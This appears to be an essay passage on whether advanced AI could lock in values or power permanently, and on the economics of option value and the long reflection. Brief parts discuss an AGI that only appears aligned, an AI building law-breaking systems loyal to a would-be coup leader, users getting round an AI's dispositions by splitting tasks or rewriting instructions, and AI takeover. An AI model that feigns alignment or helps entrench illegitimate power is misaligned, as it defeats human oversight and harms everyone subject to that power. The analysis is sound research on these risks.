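The argument assumes that the hegemon can align an AGI with a complicated constitution and know that it has succeeded. If the AGI only appears to share the constitution's goals, the constitution may not last. But an AGI with some other goal could store, check and enforce that goal by the same methods. Imperfect alignment therefore reduces the chance that the founders' values persist more than it reduces the chance that some values persist. The case for continued change is strongest if many AI systems go wrong in different ways and obstruct one another.

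Another assumption is that the AGI can apply old rules to circumstances nobody foresaw. The reloaded original would know nothing about the centuries since its training, so somebody would have to brief it, and a skilled briefer could influence its verdict. The rules will fit the world less and less well if the hegemon forbids any adaptation, but their meaning may drift if it allows adaptation. Drift might be slow enough to leave most of the constitution intact for a thousand years, but copying the weights faithfully doesn't guarantee this.

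Enforcement must also cover every system capable of serious violence. MacAskill and Davidson describe a general who plans a coup and asks an AI to build a new regiment whose systems will be loyal to him alone and capable of breaking the law. The AI obeys the law itself, but its training doesn't prohibit it from creating AI systems that don't, so it does as he asks. A constitution meant to last for centuries has to close such gaps in advance or empower someone to close them when they appear.

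Finally, the argument assumes a hegemon that no outsider can defeat. Without one, a country could still adopt the scheme within its own borders, but its constitution would last only as long as the country could defend itself, unless it later came to dominate other countries.

### Rulers and citizens who do not change

A hegemon might not need a constitution if its rulers never died. MacAskill imagines Stalin, in the 1950s, uploading his mind to a computer or training an AGI to imitate his personality closely. Copies of him could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army, leaving nobody inside the regime to succeed him or rebel. Drugs that stopped ageing would have a weaker effect, since a biological ruler can still change his mind or die in an accident. But the drugs would give rulers a selfish reason to entrench their power, because they would expect to enjoy it for much longer.

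Even mortal rulers could preserve their values if they could design the next generation. MacAskill expects most of the beings people create after AGI to be AI systems, whose makers can choose their preferences. He thinks parents may eventually be able to choose their biological children's preferences too. A dictator could then rule without secret police, because the citizens would sincerely support him.

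Design could also freeze the values of a free society. The physicist Max Planck thought that science usually advances because older scientists die and newcomers with better views replace them. If moral progress works the same way, it would slow or stop once each generation could ensure that its successors shared its moral views. Parents passing on what they believed to be good values would be enough to cause this.

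People might also make their own beliefs permanent. With enough knowledge of neural networks or brains, a believer could make his certainty immune to any future evidence, or make himself want to obey his teacher and want to keep that desire. MacAskill thinks social pressure could spread the practice beyond zealots, as communities came to expect their members to permanently reject views the community found abhorrent. The long-term danger is greatest if the people who do this also hold power for a very long time.

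All this depends on technology that does not exist. Mind uploading and precisely rewriting a brain may be much harder than building AGI. Choosing the preferences of AI systems is the most immediate possibility, because developers already try to do it.

### World government and binding commitments

A world government could arise if one country or alliance outgrew all the others combined, or if the major powers created shared institutions to manage dangerous technology and avoid a race. The second route is much more attractive, but either would remove the competition between states that has forced governments to change in the past. Whoever wrote a world constitution would therefore have far more influence over the future than the founders of any single country.

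Concentrated power doesn't settle the future immediately because, as MacAskill says, a world dictator might later give up power or think hard about his values. MacAskill considers this unlikely, since a dictator doesn't have to justify himself to opponents or even hear their arguments. He also thinks that people who seize such power are more likely than others to be sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic.

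Two countries that remain separate could agree by treaty that all their military and police AI systems will obey the treaty's terms, and each could inspect the other's systems to confirm it. Inspectors would have to be able to tell from an AGI's weights what it would do, which would require interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, to advance far beyond its present state. A third party could also run AI systems that enforced the terms on both sides. Such a treaty might prevent a war that neither country wants, but it could also remain in force after both came to regret it.

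A single state could also bind itself, for example by building a system that automatically retaliates against any attack with weapons of mass destruction, even if the retaliation would harm its own people. The threat deters attackers because nobody can withdraw it, so it would be just as hard to stop retaliation triggered by a false alarm or a badly drafted condition.

### First claims on space

Control over space could become permanent even without an AI that enforces a constitution. International relations scholars call a situation defence-dominant if holding a position is much easier than conquering it. On Earth, defence dominance has never lasted. Castles and trenches favoured defenders until new weapons overcame them. MacAskill thinks it might last between star systems, because attackers would have to cross enormous distances and a defender might surround a system with a cloud of dust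 that would destroy a spacecraft arriving at close to the speed of light.

If so, whoever receives a star system at the start could keep it indefinitely. MacAskill considers several ways to allocate star systems. "Finders keepers" would give them to whichever groups are most powerful when settlement begins, and an auction would give them to the richest. A principled allocation might avoid both results, but if the principle were wrong, that mistake would last too. Later sales and gifts could change who owns what, but they would depend heavily on the first division.

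This could matter soon after an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems rapidly improve AI. The probes would need to carry only an AGI and small machines able to build an industrial base on arrival. MacAskill estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's total output would be enough energy to send them to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. The estimate doesn't account for how hard it would be to collect the energy or build machines that survive the journey. The claim that defenders would win is also speculative, since nobody has experience of war between stars.

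Competition over space near the Earth is easier to foresee. In a November 2026 podcast episode in Forethought's newsletter *ForeWord*, Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discuss why SpaceX could give the United States about 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is in service. They consider whether the United States could use this lead to shut its rivals out of space, and how those rivals might respond with jamming, hacking, ground-based lasers or attacks on launch sites. Parrack expects the United States to build the capability to shut rivals out but not to use it. Such a lead would therefore become permanent only if the leader exploited it and its rivals failed to stop it.

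### The values and character given to AI systems

Developers may also influence the long-run future without intending to, through the character of their AI systems. MacAskill and Davidson use "character" for the stable dispositions that shape how a system handles ethically significant choices, ambiguity and conflicting considerations. They illustrate its importance with Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 received a satellite alert that the United States had launched nuclear missiles. Protocol required him to report a strike, but he correctly judged the alert to be a false alarm and did not pass it on. If AI systems held thousands of such posts, a few developers' choices about obedience and independent judgement would affect decisions in all of them.

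These choices could reinforce themselves. People who grow used to AI systems with ethical commitments may be horrified by one that helps with wrongdoing, while people who grow used to AI that acts purely as a tool may expect help with anything legal. Companies would build for whichever expectation had formed. MacAskill and Davidson add that employees may resist changing what they have done before, and that each generation of AI systems will help to develop the next. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* also raises the possibility that the behaviour of current models will transfer to later ones by default.

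MacAskill and Davidson take seriously the objection that these choices will have little lasting effect. Companies whose AI systems refuse too much may lose customers and military contracts, and users can get round a system's character by dividing up a task, rewriting the system's instructions or retraining it. A leader set on taking power will usually ignore an AI adviser's protests. MacAskill and Davidson reply that competition leaves room for AI systems to differ, as today's leading models do. A single leading company might also face little competition at the crucial time. And because constitutional crises are rare, the market would do little to shape how an AI system behaves in one.

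MacAskill and Davidson's argument supports a weak form of lock-in. A company can retrain its models, and a government can order it to, so most decisions about an AI's character are much easier to reverse than an AI-enforced constitution. They expect most of the effect to come before superintelligence, and say only that a lasting effect on superintelligence itself is possible. A decision would be harder to reverse if it shaped the beings who might object to it. For example, if developers trained AI systems to prefer servitude, and those systems turned out to have interests of their own, they would not ask for a change.

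### Locked outcomes and locked procedures

A constitution can lock in an outcome, such as permanent rule by one family, or a procedure, such as an election every five years, which leaves open who will govern and what they will do. Many constitutions lock in both. Article V of the US Constitution, for example, sets out how to amend it, but also provides that no state may lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent.

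A locked procedure leaves more options open, but it can still decide the result in advance. If a world constitution gave every AI system one vote, the systems that copied themselves fastest would soon hold most of the power. An auction of star systems would favour whoever was rich at the time. An election offers little choice if the government has designed the voters to support it. A locked procedure therefore preserves options only if participants could come to want something different, hear the case for it, and win.

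MacAskill is more concerned with whether values persist than with whether any particular regime survives, and he includes values that come with a procedure for revising them. A society might permanently adopt the rule that it will believe whatever careful reflection recommends. If the rule defined reflection badly, for instance by excluding some people from the discussion, later reflection might never expose the error.

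Lock-in can also be full or partial. It is partial if it covers only one territory, a share of the world's resources, or a single subject, as a ban on one weapon would. A totalitarian regime that permanently held 1% of all resources would be a disaster for its subjects but would leave most of the future open. Lock-in can also be partial in probability, if an event makes one outcome much more likely but not certain.

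Three questions help distinguish these cases: who could reverse the arrangement, what they would have to give up to do so, and how long the arrangement would last if nobody did. The table applies these questions to five examples, assuming the technology works as intended.

| Arrangement | What it fixes | Who could reverse it | Cost of reversal | Likely duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World dictatorship with loyal AI forces | Outcome, full | The dictator | Loss of his own power; for anyone else, a war they would probably lose | As long as he or his copies last |
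| AI-enforced treaty with no exit clause | Outcome, on the subjects it covers | Nobody, even if all parties agree | Defeating the enforcing systems | Indefinite |
| First division of star systems | Outcome, as regards resources | Owners, by sale or gift | Loss of the resources; for conquerors, perhaps prohibitive | As long as defence is easier than attack |
| World constitution that people can amend | Procedure | The required majority | Persuading enough voters | Until they amend it |
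| A norm that AI systems obey almost any lawful order | Outcome, partial | Developers and regulators | Retraining, and lost customers | Years, or longer if later models inherit it |

Whether an arrangement can be reversed may change over time. An amendable world constitution becomes a dictatorship in practice if one group gains permanent control of the majority needed to amend it. A dictatorship may look reversible for years because its leader promises elections. For an arrangement to be reversible, people who would want to reverse it must also have the means to do so.

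### How likely lasting lock-in is

People have often tried to make their values permanent. MacAskill gives the example of Pope Innocent III, whose crusade of 1209–1229 killed about 200,000 Cathars, members of an unorthodox Christian sect in southern France. By 1350 Catharism had disappeared from Europe. Rulers who aren't fanatics may also want to lock in their values. Anyone who sincerely fears a fascist takeover in a later century may think it reckless to leave that possibility open, and fascists could reason the same way about liberal democracy. Justified or not, this motive is common enough that technical difficulty may be the main obstacle to lock-in.

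The usual argument against lasting lock-in is that rivals copy technology, form alliances and exploit weaknesses, so a regime that refuses to change may fall behind. MacAskill replies that an intelligence explosion could turn a small lead into decisive superiority, and that strong defences or enforceable treaties could preserve a balance of power even if nobody won. These outcomes are plausible but uncertain. A small lead might disappear if someone stole the AGI's weights, and any strong defence could face a new form of attack until technology stops advancing.

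Unforeseen change is also hard to rule out. MacAskill expects it to decline as society approaches technological maturity, the hypothetical point when people have discovered every major technology. Better forecasting would prevent many errors, and richer societies would withstand more disasters. None of this helps a regime that must survive the period before maturity, when new weapons and ideologies may appear faster than ever.

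But the regime can secure its power in stages, without a perfect plan at the start. MacAskill supposes that the leaders of a world government can expect to hold power for ten years. They use that time to secure the next twenty years, then use those twenty to secure the next forty, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If each stage has a 95% chance of success, the regime has about a 70% chance of getting through seven stages, which together last 1,270 years. If it instead faced a constant 5% risk of losing power each decade, its chance of lasting that long would be about 0.15%.

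A constant 5% chance of failure per stage would still end the regime eventually, though very slowly. If its leaders halved the chance of failure at each stage (5%, 2.5%, 1.25% and so on), they would have about a 90% chance of never losing power. In the same way, a falling hazard rate gives humanity a chance of surviving for ever, and a temporary halt to dangerous AI could last if each period of calm were used to improve inspection in the next. But an arrangement may become impossible to stop early on, while it still looks temporary. An emergency government with ten years of secure power may already have reached that point.

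These are arguments about what could happen, and the evidence for them is thin. Holden Karnofsky has argued that this may be the most important century in history. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, he names lock-in as a weak point of his case and describes his main treatment of it as "pretty hand-wavy". MacAskill is also far from certain. He expects the variance in the value of the future (how widely the possible values spread around their average) to fall by about a third this century, and he attributes most of the fall to causes other than extinction or an AI takeover.

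This estimate describes partial lock-in. Suppose the future will be worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability. If this century's events raised the probability of either outcome to 79%, the variance would fall by about a third. That is a large change, but the other outcome would still be possible.

*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a critical commentary, accepts much of his case that events this century could have lasting effects, but objects that he gives no evidence that anyone can predict how those events will change the future's value. Narrowing the range of possible futures might hardly change the expected value. In the commentary's example, the chance of a good future becomes either 79% or 21%, and if the two are equally likely, the average is still 50%. People can improve the future only if they can tell in advance which choices improve the odds.

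MacAskill replies to a similar worry that most people who fear an AI takeover already make such judgements. An AI that displaced humanity would probably build a civilisation of its own, so anyone who calls the takeover bad in the long run is judging that this civilisation would be worse than a human one. He sees no strong reason why people could judge that but not whether American or Chinese dominance would lead to a better future. His reply shows that his critics may be inconsistent, but not that either judgement is reliable. Predictions seem most reliable in extreme cases, such as a sadistic dictator who can never lose power. They are much less reliable when the choice is between two decent constitutions whose flaws may take centuries to appear.

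## Why keeping options open has value

If nobody can yet tell which of two decent constitutions has the worse flaws, that is a reason to make neither permanent, because later generations may know enough to choose better. How strong a reason it is depends on what they would learn, what might go wrong in the meantime, and whether the people in charge by then would act on that knowledge.

### Three meanings of optionality

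"Optionality" can refer to three properties of an arrangement, which don't always go together:

- reachability, the range of futures that are still physically possible;
- reversibility, how cheaply people can undo a choice once they have made it;
- steering capacity, whether anyone has both the power and the motive to choose well.

A world dictator with perfectly loyal AI forces may leave nearly every future reachable, and he could quickly reverse most of his own policies. But his world lacks steering capacity, because he doesn't want to choose well and nobody else has the power to. A careful, well-governed society that had already given the star systems to permanent owners might have excellent judgement, but it would have much less left to decide.

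Reversibility comes in degrees. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of a primary forest cleared for farming. A secondary forest may grow back and look just like the old one, but its ecology will differ. Political choices are often only partly reversible too. A government that disbands its AI inspectorate can hire new inspectors a decade later, but it will still lack ten years of records.

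### Why counting futures is a poor measure

The simplest measure of optionality would be the number of futures that people can still reach, but that number depends on how finely one describes them. One commenter on *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed*, a post on an effective altruism forum, imagines machines that intend to turn the universe into paperclips and pause to reflect on whether the paperclips should be green or blue. Each extra colour would increase the number of possible futures without making the range of options more valuable.

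Counting possibilities also treats every decision as a loss. Greaves gives the example of someone who skips a party and so perhaps rules out a lifelong relationship with a person they would have met there. If possibilities can only disappear, the count can only fall, whatever anyone does. Worse, a terrible possibility adds as much to the count as a wonderful one, so a world would score higher for keeping the means to destroy itself.

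Greaves's example of a dictatorship with a 1% chance of overthrow showed that looking only at the best reachable future fails too. She and Ord both discuss another fix, which is to measure how well the future would be expected to go if humanity followed the best course open to it. Greaves rejects this too, arguing that a permanent dictatorship is a catastrophe precisely because nobody expects humanity to follow the best course under it. The measure assumes perfect steering capacity, so it leaves out the most important defect of such a world.

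That leaves expected value as the usable measure. Brauner and Grosse-Holz point out in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* that option value is part of expected value rather than a separate kind of value, so a perfect calculation would include it. They discuss it separately because it is easy to overlook. Some people may also value having a choice for its own sake, but that would need a different argument.

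### Option value in economics

Economists developed the theory of option value for decisions about wild land. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and Henry's *Investment decisions under uncertainty* both reached the central result in 1974. Henry considered whether planners should build a ring road around Paris through public forests. The usual method was to replace each uncertain benefit with its average and compare the totals. Henry proved that planners who do this make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are indifferent to risk.

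Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the argument with two periods. A planner decides now whether to develop a tract of land, and if it is still wild in the second period, decides again. Development is irreversible. Let θ stand for everything the planner doesn't yet know about the later benefits but will learn before the second decision. Let B(0, θ) be the second-period benefit if the land stays wild, and B(1, θ) the benefit if someone develops it. A planner who keeps the land wild and chooses after learning θ can expect a second-period benefit of

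E[max{B(0, θ), B(1, θ)}],

where E means the average over all possible values of θ, weighted by their probabilities. A planner who keeps the land wild for now but must fix the second decision in advance can expect only

max{E[B(0, θ)], E[B(1, θ)]}.

The first amount is never smaller than the second. For each value of θ, the better option yields at least as much as the one the planner would have fixed in advance, so the average is at least as large too. The difference is the option value, which environmental economists often call quasi-option value. It is zero if the same option is best whatever the planner learns.

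The OECD chapter gives the example of a forest that may contain valuable genetic information. If it does, preserving the forest in both periods is worth 320, and if it doesn't, preserving it is worth 60. Waiting one period and then converting the forest to farmland is worth 140 in either case. If the two cases are equally likely, committing to preserve the forest forever is worth 190 on average. Waiting to find out, and then preserving the forest only if the information is there, is worth (320 + 140)/2, or 230. The option value is the difference, 40. Converting the forest immediately would make sense only if it were worth more than 230, but the usual method sets the threshold at 190.

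Fisher stresses that postponing a decision produces this gain only if the planner learns something by waiting and can still change course. A century-long AI treaty would have no option value of this kind if nobody studied the questions it postponed, and neither would a century of excellent research under a constitution that nobody could amend.

Option value is never negative in this model, but waiting can still be a mistake because the planner gives up whatever development would have yielded in the first period. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) distinguishes the net value of preserving the land from the value of learning once it has been preserved, which is what Arrow, Fisher and Henry measured. Someone deciding whether to wait needs to know the net value.

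Waiting may also do irreversible damage. The OECD chapter discusses the argument that governments should postpone action on climate change until the science improves. Waiting would keep them from spending money they could never recover, but the planet would warm in the meantime, perhaps irreversibly. Option value alone doesn't determine which loss is worse.

The simple result also covers only an all-or-nothing choice. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, notes that some conclusions change if planners can develop the land by degrees. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, a paper on investment under uncertainty, finds that the case for holding back applies more widely than economists had recognised, but that it fails if people are very reluctant to shift consumption from one time to another.

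The theory also does not show that option value is large. The OECD chapter describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which Bulte and colleagues found that uncertainty justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as what the forests were worth to the rest of the world.

### A worked example

Suppose a world government has to choose between two constitutions, plan A and plan B. Plan A is the better one with probability 0.6. The right plan yields 100, the wrong plan 20, and a catastrophe 0. If the government commits now, it should choose plan A, which has an expected value of

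0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 20 = 68.

Alternatively, it can wait for an answer that is 90% reliable, whichever plan is right, and follow it. If waiting is free, its expected value is

0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 20 = 92.

The option is therefore worth 24. If waiting adds a probability c of a catastrophe that committing immediately would have avoided, then waiting is worth (1 − c) × 92, which equals 68 when c is about 26%. The government should wait if the added risk is lower than that and commit if it is higher.

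The 26% limit covers all the risk that accumulates while the government waits. If existential risk stayed at one in six per century, Ord's estimate for this one, and committing would remove it at once, the government could wait only about 165 years before reaching the limit. At 1% per century, it could wait about 3,000 years. Long deliberation is therefore worth the risk only in a world that is already fairly safe, which is why Ord puts existential security before the long reflection.

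The answer also has to be more likely to be right than the government's present opinion. If it is right with probability q, following it is worth 20 + 80q, which exceeds 68 only if q is above 0.6. If the government waits and gets an answer that is right only 55% of the time, it should choose plan A whatever the answer is.

So far the government has always used the answer. Suppose instead that whoever is in power when the answer arrives uses it with probability u, and otherwise picks a plan at random. A random choice is worth 60, the average of 100 and 20, so waiting without added risk is worth

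92u + 60(1 − u) = 60 + 32u.

This equals 68 when u is 0.25. If waiting also adds a 10% risk of catastrophe, the break-even condition is 0.9 × (60 + 32u) = 68, which raises u to about 0.49. In that case, a government should commit now if it expects its successors to ignore the answer more than about half the time.

These thresholds depend heavily on what successors do if they ignore the answer:

| What successors do if they ignore the answer | Break-even u without added risk | Break-even u with 10% added risk |
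|---|---|---|
| Choose plan A, as the present government would | 0 | 0.31 |
| Choose at random | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| Choose whichever plan is wrong | 0.67 | 0.77 |

Waiting does little harm if our successors stick to today's best guess. But it is a bad idea if they would reliably choose the wrong plan, perhaps because it keeps them in power, unless such successors are unlikely to be in charge.

The example also shows the value of reversibility. The government might adopt plan A now but keep the ability to switch to plan B later, with a loss of 10 in value if it switches. There is a 42% chance that the answer will favour plan B, so if later governments always act on the answer, this provisional commitment is worth 92 − 0.42 × 10, or 87.8. That is nearly as much as waiting. If plan A removes a danger that would persist during the wait, the provisional commitment is better than waiting when that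 danger exceeds about 5%. If switching would lose more than about 57, nobody would have reason to switch, and the commitment would be worth only 68, the same as a permanent one. A treaty that has to be renewed every twenty years might therefore be better than either permanent rules or no rules, provided each renewal is a genuine decision.

### Not knowing what is valuable

The uncertainty in the example could be about facts, such as which constitution would be more stable, or about morality. Two governments that agreed on every fact might still disagree about whether the welfare of digital minds matters as much as human welfare, or about how much happiness it would take to outweigh a life of torture.

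Bostrom applied option value to moral uncertainty in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). People today may be badly confused about what would count as a great success for humanity, and may be unable to imagine the best outcomes. If so, he argued, there is great option value in preserving, and ideally improving, humanity's ability to recognise what is valuable and steer toward it. He thought the best way to make a valuable future more likely is plausibly to ensure that future humanity has great power and tends to use it wisely, which requires avoiding existential catastrophe.

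Bostrom's argument is mainly about a civilisation's capacity to steer its future. Survival and avoiding a permanent tyranny are preconditions for this, but neither guarantees that a powerful later civilisation will use its power well. Keeping options open also gives people with opposed moral views a common aim. Someone who thinks the best future contains trillions of happy people and someone who would prefer a small, peaceful population can both want the decision to be made by people who understand the question better.

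Moral uncertainty makes the calculation harder, because the figures 100 and 20 have to be on a common scale, and philosophers don't agree on how to compare a gain under one moral theory with a loss under another. Without such a scale, the case for waiting holds only if the outcome is better by each theory's own standards when people choose after reflection.

It is also uncertain whether reflection would produce a reliable answer. Brauner and Grosse-Holz give several reasons for optimism: people in the future will probably be more intelligent and have more time to deliberate, philosophy will have advanced, and new technology might even give people a better idea of what other beings experience. But Brauner and Grosse-Holz acknowledge that the result of moral reflection may depend heavily on where it starts, and that values may drift. The drift could be fast and wide among digital minds, since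 they would lack the common brain structure that limits how far human cultures diverge.

If values change over time without improving, later generations will be no more likely than we are to be right, and deferring to their values gains nothing. The argument for keeping options open is therefore most persuasive to people who doubt their own values but trust the process that would revise them. People who are sure of their values may still want to wait for better information.

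### Whether option value favours survival

A more controversial argument uses option value to justify preventing human extinction even if we're unsure whether humanity's future will be good on balance. Our descendants might, for example, spread vast amounts of suffering through space. The argument is that survivors who discovered that space settlement was bad could decide against it, whereas nobody could bring humanity back.

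Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept this argument only in part. To make a better decision than we could, later people would need better values, a better understanding of what space settlement would be like, or more willingness to act on moral reasons. To call settlement off, they would also have to resist strong economic incentives and stop every group that wanted to leave. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think later people would have to pass a high threshold in all these respects, so slight progress would not be enough.

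People would meet that standard in the futures where it matters least. A civilisation careful and unselfish enough to give up space for moral reasons would probably have settled it fairly humanely. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect most of the harm to come from indifferent or malicious rulers, such as a misaligned AI, who would not give up anything for our moral reasons.

They illustrate this with invented values for space settlement, which depend on who controls the future and which moral view turns out to be correct:

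| Correct moral view | Indifferent rulers | Good rulers |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing suffering matters most | −100 | −10, or 0 if they can decide against settlement |
| Creating happiness also matters | −5 | 100 |

If all four cases are equally likely, the average is −3.75 without the option and −1.25 with it. The option is worth only 2.5 because it changes just one case, in which little was at stake. If indifferent rulers also called off settlement whenever it was harmful, the average would be 25 and the option would be worth 28.75. The option therefore loses more than nine tenths of its potential value because indifferent rulers will not use it.

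In a separate model, Brauner and Grosse-Holz put the value of the future between −0.9 and 0.9 with 90% confidence, and find an option value of 0.07. They conclude that option value counts only slightly in favour of survival. The option is worth a lot to pessimists who mainly doubt their own moral views and trust later people to resolve the doubt, but almost nothing to those who expect later people not to care.

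Their case for preventing extinction therefore rests mostly on other arguments. They think later agents are more likely to share our considered values, or to care about unrelated things, than to want the opposite of what we want. If humanity died out, aliens or an uncontrolled AI might settle space instead and do worse. Efforts to prevent extinction also tend to prevent smaller catastrophes and encourage cooperation between countries.

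Survivors might also discover suffering elsewhere in the universe that they could relieve. Brauner and Grosse-Holz make a rough estimate from the standpoint of someone who cares only about reducing harm. They assume a 20% chance that the universe already contains things that matter morally, in which case later people would spend a quarter of their altruistic resources on reducing harm there. If those people devote forty times as many resources to altruistic ends as to harmful ones, they would prevent about twice as much harm as they create. At a ratio of twenty to one the two amounts would be equal, and at lower ratios survival would do more harm than good by this standard. Brauner and Grosse-Holz call the inputs "wild guesses", so the estimate can't settle whether survival would reduce harm overall.

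Critics especially concerned with s-risks, meaning risks of suffering on an astronomical scale, argue that option value offers little protection against the worst futures. *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed* argues that the inhabitants of a terrible world are unlikely to be able or willing to reflect carefully and agree to end it. If they were, the world would probably not have become so terrible. The post also quotes Lukas Gloor, who argues in *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems* that relying on later deliberation protects against suffering in the situation where protection is least necessary. He expects most future suffering to come from accidentally passing a point of no return, after which compassionate people no longer have control.

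Anthony DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, which the post also quotes, gives two ways this could happen. People might settle space before reflecting together, and the distances between their civilisations would then make it very hard to coordinate on any moral priority. Or AI systems might permanently take power from humans and cause enormous suffering. In both cases intelligent life survives and reachability may remain high, but humanity can no longer steer the future. DiGiovanni concludes that option value gives no special reason to prioritise preventing extinction over preventing these outcomes.

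The two sides disagree less about option value than about what to do. Gloor grants that because later people may learn things that change the overall assessment, option value makes preventing extinction considerably more important, though not overwhelmingly so. Brauner and Grosse-Holz want preventing extinction to be a key part of work on the long-term future, alongside improving that future if humanity survives. The forum post explicitly rejects increasing extinction risk and asks for more work on the quality of the future. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how likely the worst futures are and how much happiness, if any, could compensate for them.

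A deeper problem is that the people who keep an option open are not the people who will use it. In Fisher's model, option value can't be negative because the same planner waits, learns and decides, with the same aims throughout. The proof doesn't apply if someone with different aims makes the later decision. Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept that option value in the general sense can be negative if later agents have bad values or poor judgement. They exempt only the narrow option of refusing space settlement for moral reasons, because people deciding on moral grounds would be unlikely to refuse settlement if it were good.

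One commenter on the forum post argues that the case for keeping options open is strongest when the options are one's own, and that even then a person may become selfish or lose their ideals. Humanity as a whole is a very different agent. Even after thorough reflection, it might accept enormous suffering for great benefits elsewhere, or insist on cruel punishments. This objection is stronger than the one about dictators because it also applies to free and thoughtful societies. But it counts against settling the future now as well, since the people with the power to do that belong to the same humanity.

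Most of these objections concern the use of option value to argue for survival. They don't show that trying to preserve options is pointless in general, though another commenter complains that the post's title suggests this. If options go unused mainly because rulers are indifferent, then keeping such rulers from gaining permanent power preserves option value, and it would help whether the future looks good or bad on average. In the worked example, this would raise u. An endgame might do this by giving several independent groups the power to investigate and reverse decisions, so that correcting a mistake doesn't depend on the goodwill of the person who made it.

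Reducing the risk of bad lock-in may not always be good, because an undesirable lock-in might still prevent something worse. The post's author made this point in reply to a commenter who had suggested that reducing the risk is good however the future looks.

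## The long reflection and the case for deciding later

Keeping options open has little value unless someone later examines them and chooses well. The long reflection, the second phase of Ord's plan for humanity, is the best-known proposal for doing this.

### What would wait and what would carry on

Supporters have suggested very different lengths for the long reflection. The EA Forum wiki entry *Long reflection* collects several. Ord wrote in *The Precipice* of centuries or more. Hilary Greaves and colleagues, in a 2019 research agenda for Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, suggested perhaps tens of thousands of years, and MacAskill spoke in a 2018 interview of perhaps a million. Stocker's critical essay *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* quotes another interview, in which MacAskill imagined 10 billion people debating for 10,000 years and called this "absolutely nothing" for a species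 that might last billions of years. These figures make most sense as claims about how much time the question would be worth, since nobody knows how long an answer would take.

Ord has since explained what he had in mind for the long reflection, in the comments on *The Long (Self-)Correction*, a post by Wei Dai, who writes about AI and philosophy. He would ideally allow it thousands of years, and at most millions. Only radical technologies and choices would have to wait, such as superintelligence or the spread of humanity through the galaxy. People would postpone each of these until they were sure the risk was low, found that they couldn't avoid it, or worked out a safer version. They could then adopt any that seemed worthwhile without waiting for the reflection to end.

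Everything else could go on, including ordinary research, trade and politics. Ord would also welcome narrow tools that help people think, such as Wikipedia, theorem provers and Mathematica. He doesn't want a central institute to run the process. He thinks philosophy, politics, religion and civil society have produced dramatic moral improvement over thousands of years, and the long reflection would let them continue. He is wary of formal procedures because they might make getting stuck more likely.

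MacAskill's early description of the long reflection set it in a more advanced world, with "vast intelligence compared to what we have now", which leaves it unclear whether superintelligence comes first. Ord says he pictured the reflection happening before superintelligence, and thinks MacAskill did too. The order matters a great deal because reflecting first requires everyone to refrain from building superintelligence until the reflection is finished, while building it first means humanity has already taken the most dangerous of the steps that Ord wanted to postpone.

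### What the proposal needs from ethics

The case for reflection starts from past moral errors. MacAskill's example is Aristotle, who was brilliant, morally serious and ahead of his time on many issues, yet thought slavery was justified because some people could not live well without it. If he could be so badly wrong, people today are probably making comparable mistakes, and they could soon have the power to make them permanent.

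There also has to be something for reflection to find. For moral realists, reflection is a search for moral facts that don't depend on anyone's opinion. Antirealists deny that such facts exist, but they may still care about what they would value if they knew more and thought more carefully. The long reflection can therefore make sense on either view. On the antirealist view, however, different people might end up with different improved values, which raises the question of whose should count.

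Stocker doubts that there is a single best answer. He follows the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that genuine values can be incompatible. Athens had broad citizenship and political participation, while Sparta had kings, an aristocracy and compulsory military service, and neither could have had the other's virtues without giving up its own. If Berlin was right, reflection might end with several good ways to organise society and no way to rank them. That would still be worth knowing before anyone imposed one of them everywhere, but it would remove the hope of a final answer that everyone could support.

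Reflection must also improve people's judgement, and Dai thinks more time alone wouldn't do that. In his view, humans lack a workable moral theory, are bad at philosophy and long-range strategy, and don't realise how bad they are. He also thinks much of their morality is a contest for status, and that flattery or a plausible argument can easily mislead them. He proposes a "long self-correction" to fix these faults before anyone builds extremely powerful technology, but he isn't sure it would succeed.

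Ord agrees with much of this diagnosis and regards self-correction as part of the long reflection, but he and Dai disagree about the order of events. Dai thinks humanity can't be existentially secure until the correction is largely complete, because a civilisation safe from every weapon could still persuade itself to adopt terrible values, or stop reflecting too early out of overconfidence. Ord would still deal with the urgent risks first. He expects the traps Dai describes to develop slowly enough for people to learn about and avoid them, though he concedes that "first remove all traps, then reflect" is a simplification. If Dai is right, the first two phases of Ord's plan overlap, and a low risk of extinction doesn't show that the first phase is over.

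### Whether reflection would converge

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill ask whether, under reasonably good conditions, most people with power would reach an accurate view of what makes the future good and be motivated to act on it. If so, it would hardly matter who did the thinking, and even a world dictator might bring about an excellent future. Moorhouse and MacAskill do not believe this, though a surprising number of people who read their drafts did.

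Health, wealth and freedom are useful for almost any purpose, so people with very different worldviews already agree on their value. This agreement is a reason for hope, but it may not extend to how people would use more advanced technology. Someone who thinks that only pleasure matters and someone who thinks that people should get what they want will both support curing malaria. If technology let them redesign minds, the first might aim for undifferentiated bliss with few desires, which the second might consider nearly worthless. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to two people who walk in different directions from the same spot and are still close together after ten metres, but may be very far apart after a hundred miles.

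Some of today's agreement also comes from pressure to conform. In 1890, when the US government was pressing the Mormon Church to give up polygamy, the Church's president announced a divine revelation against it, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Groups might stop agreeing if they no longer needed one another's goodwill.

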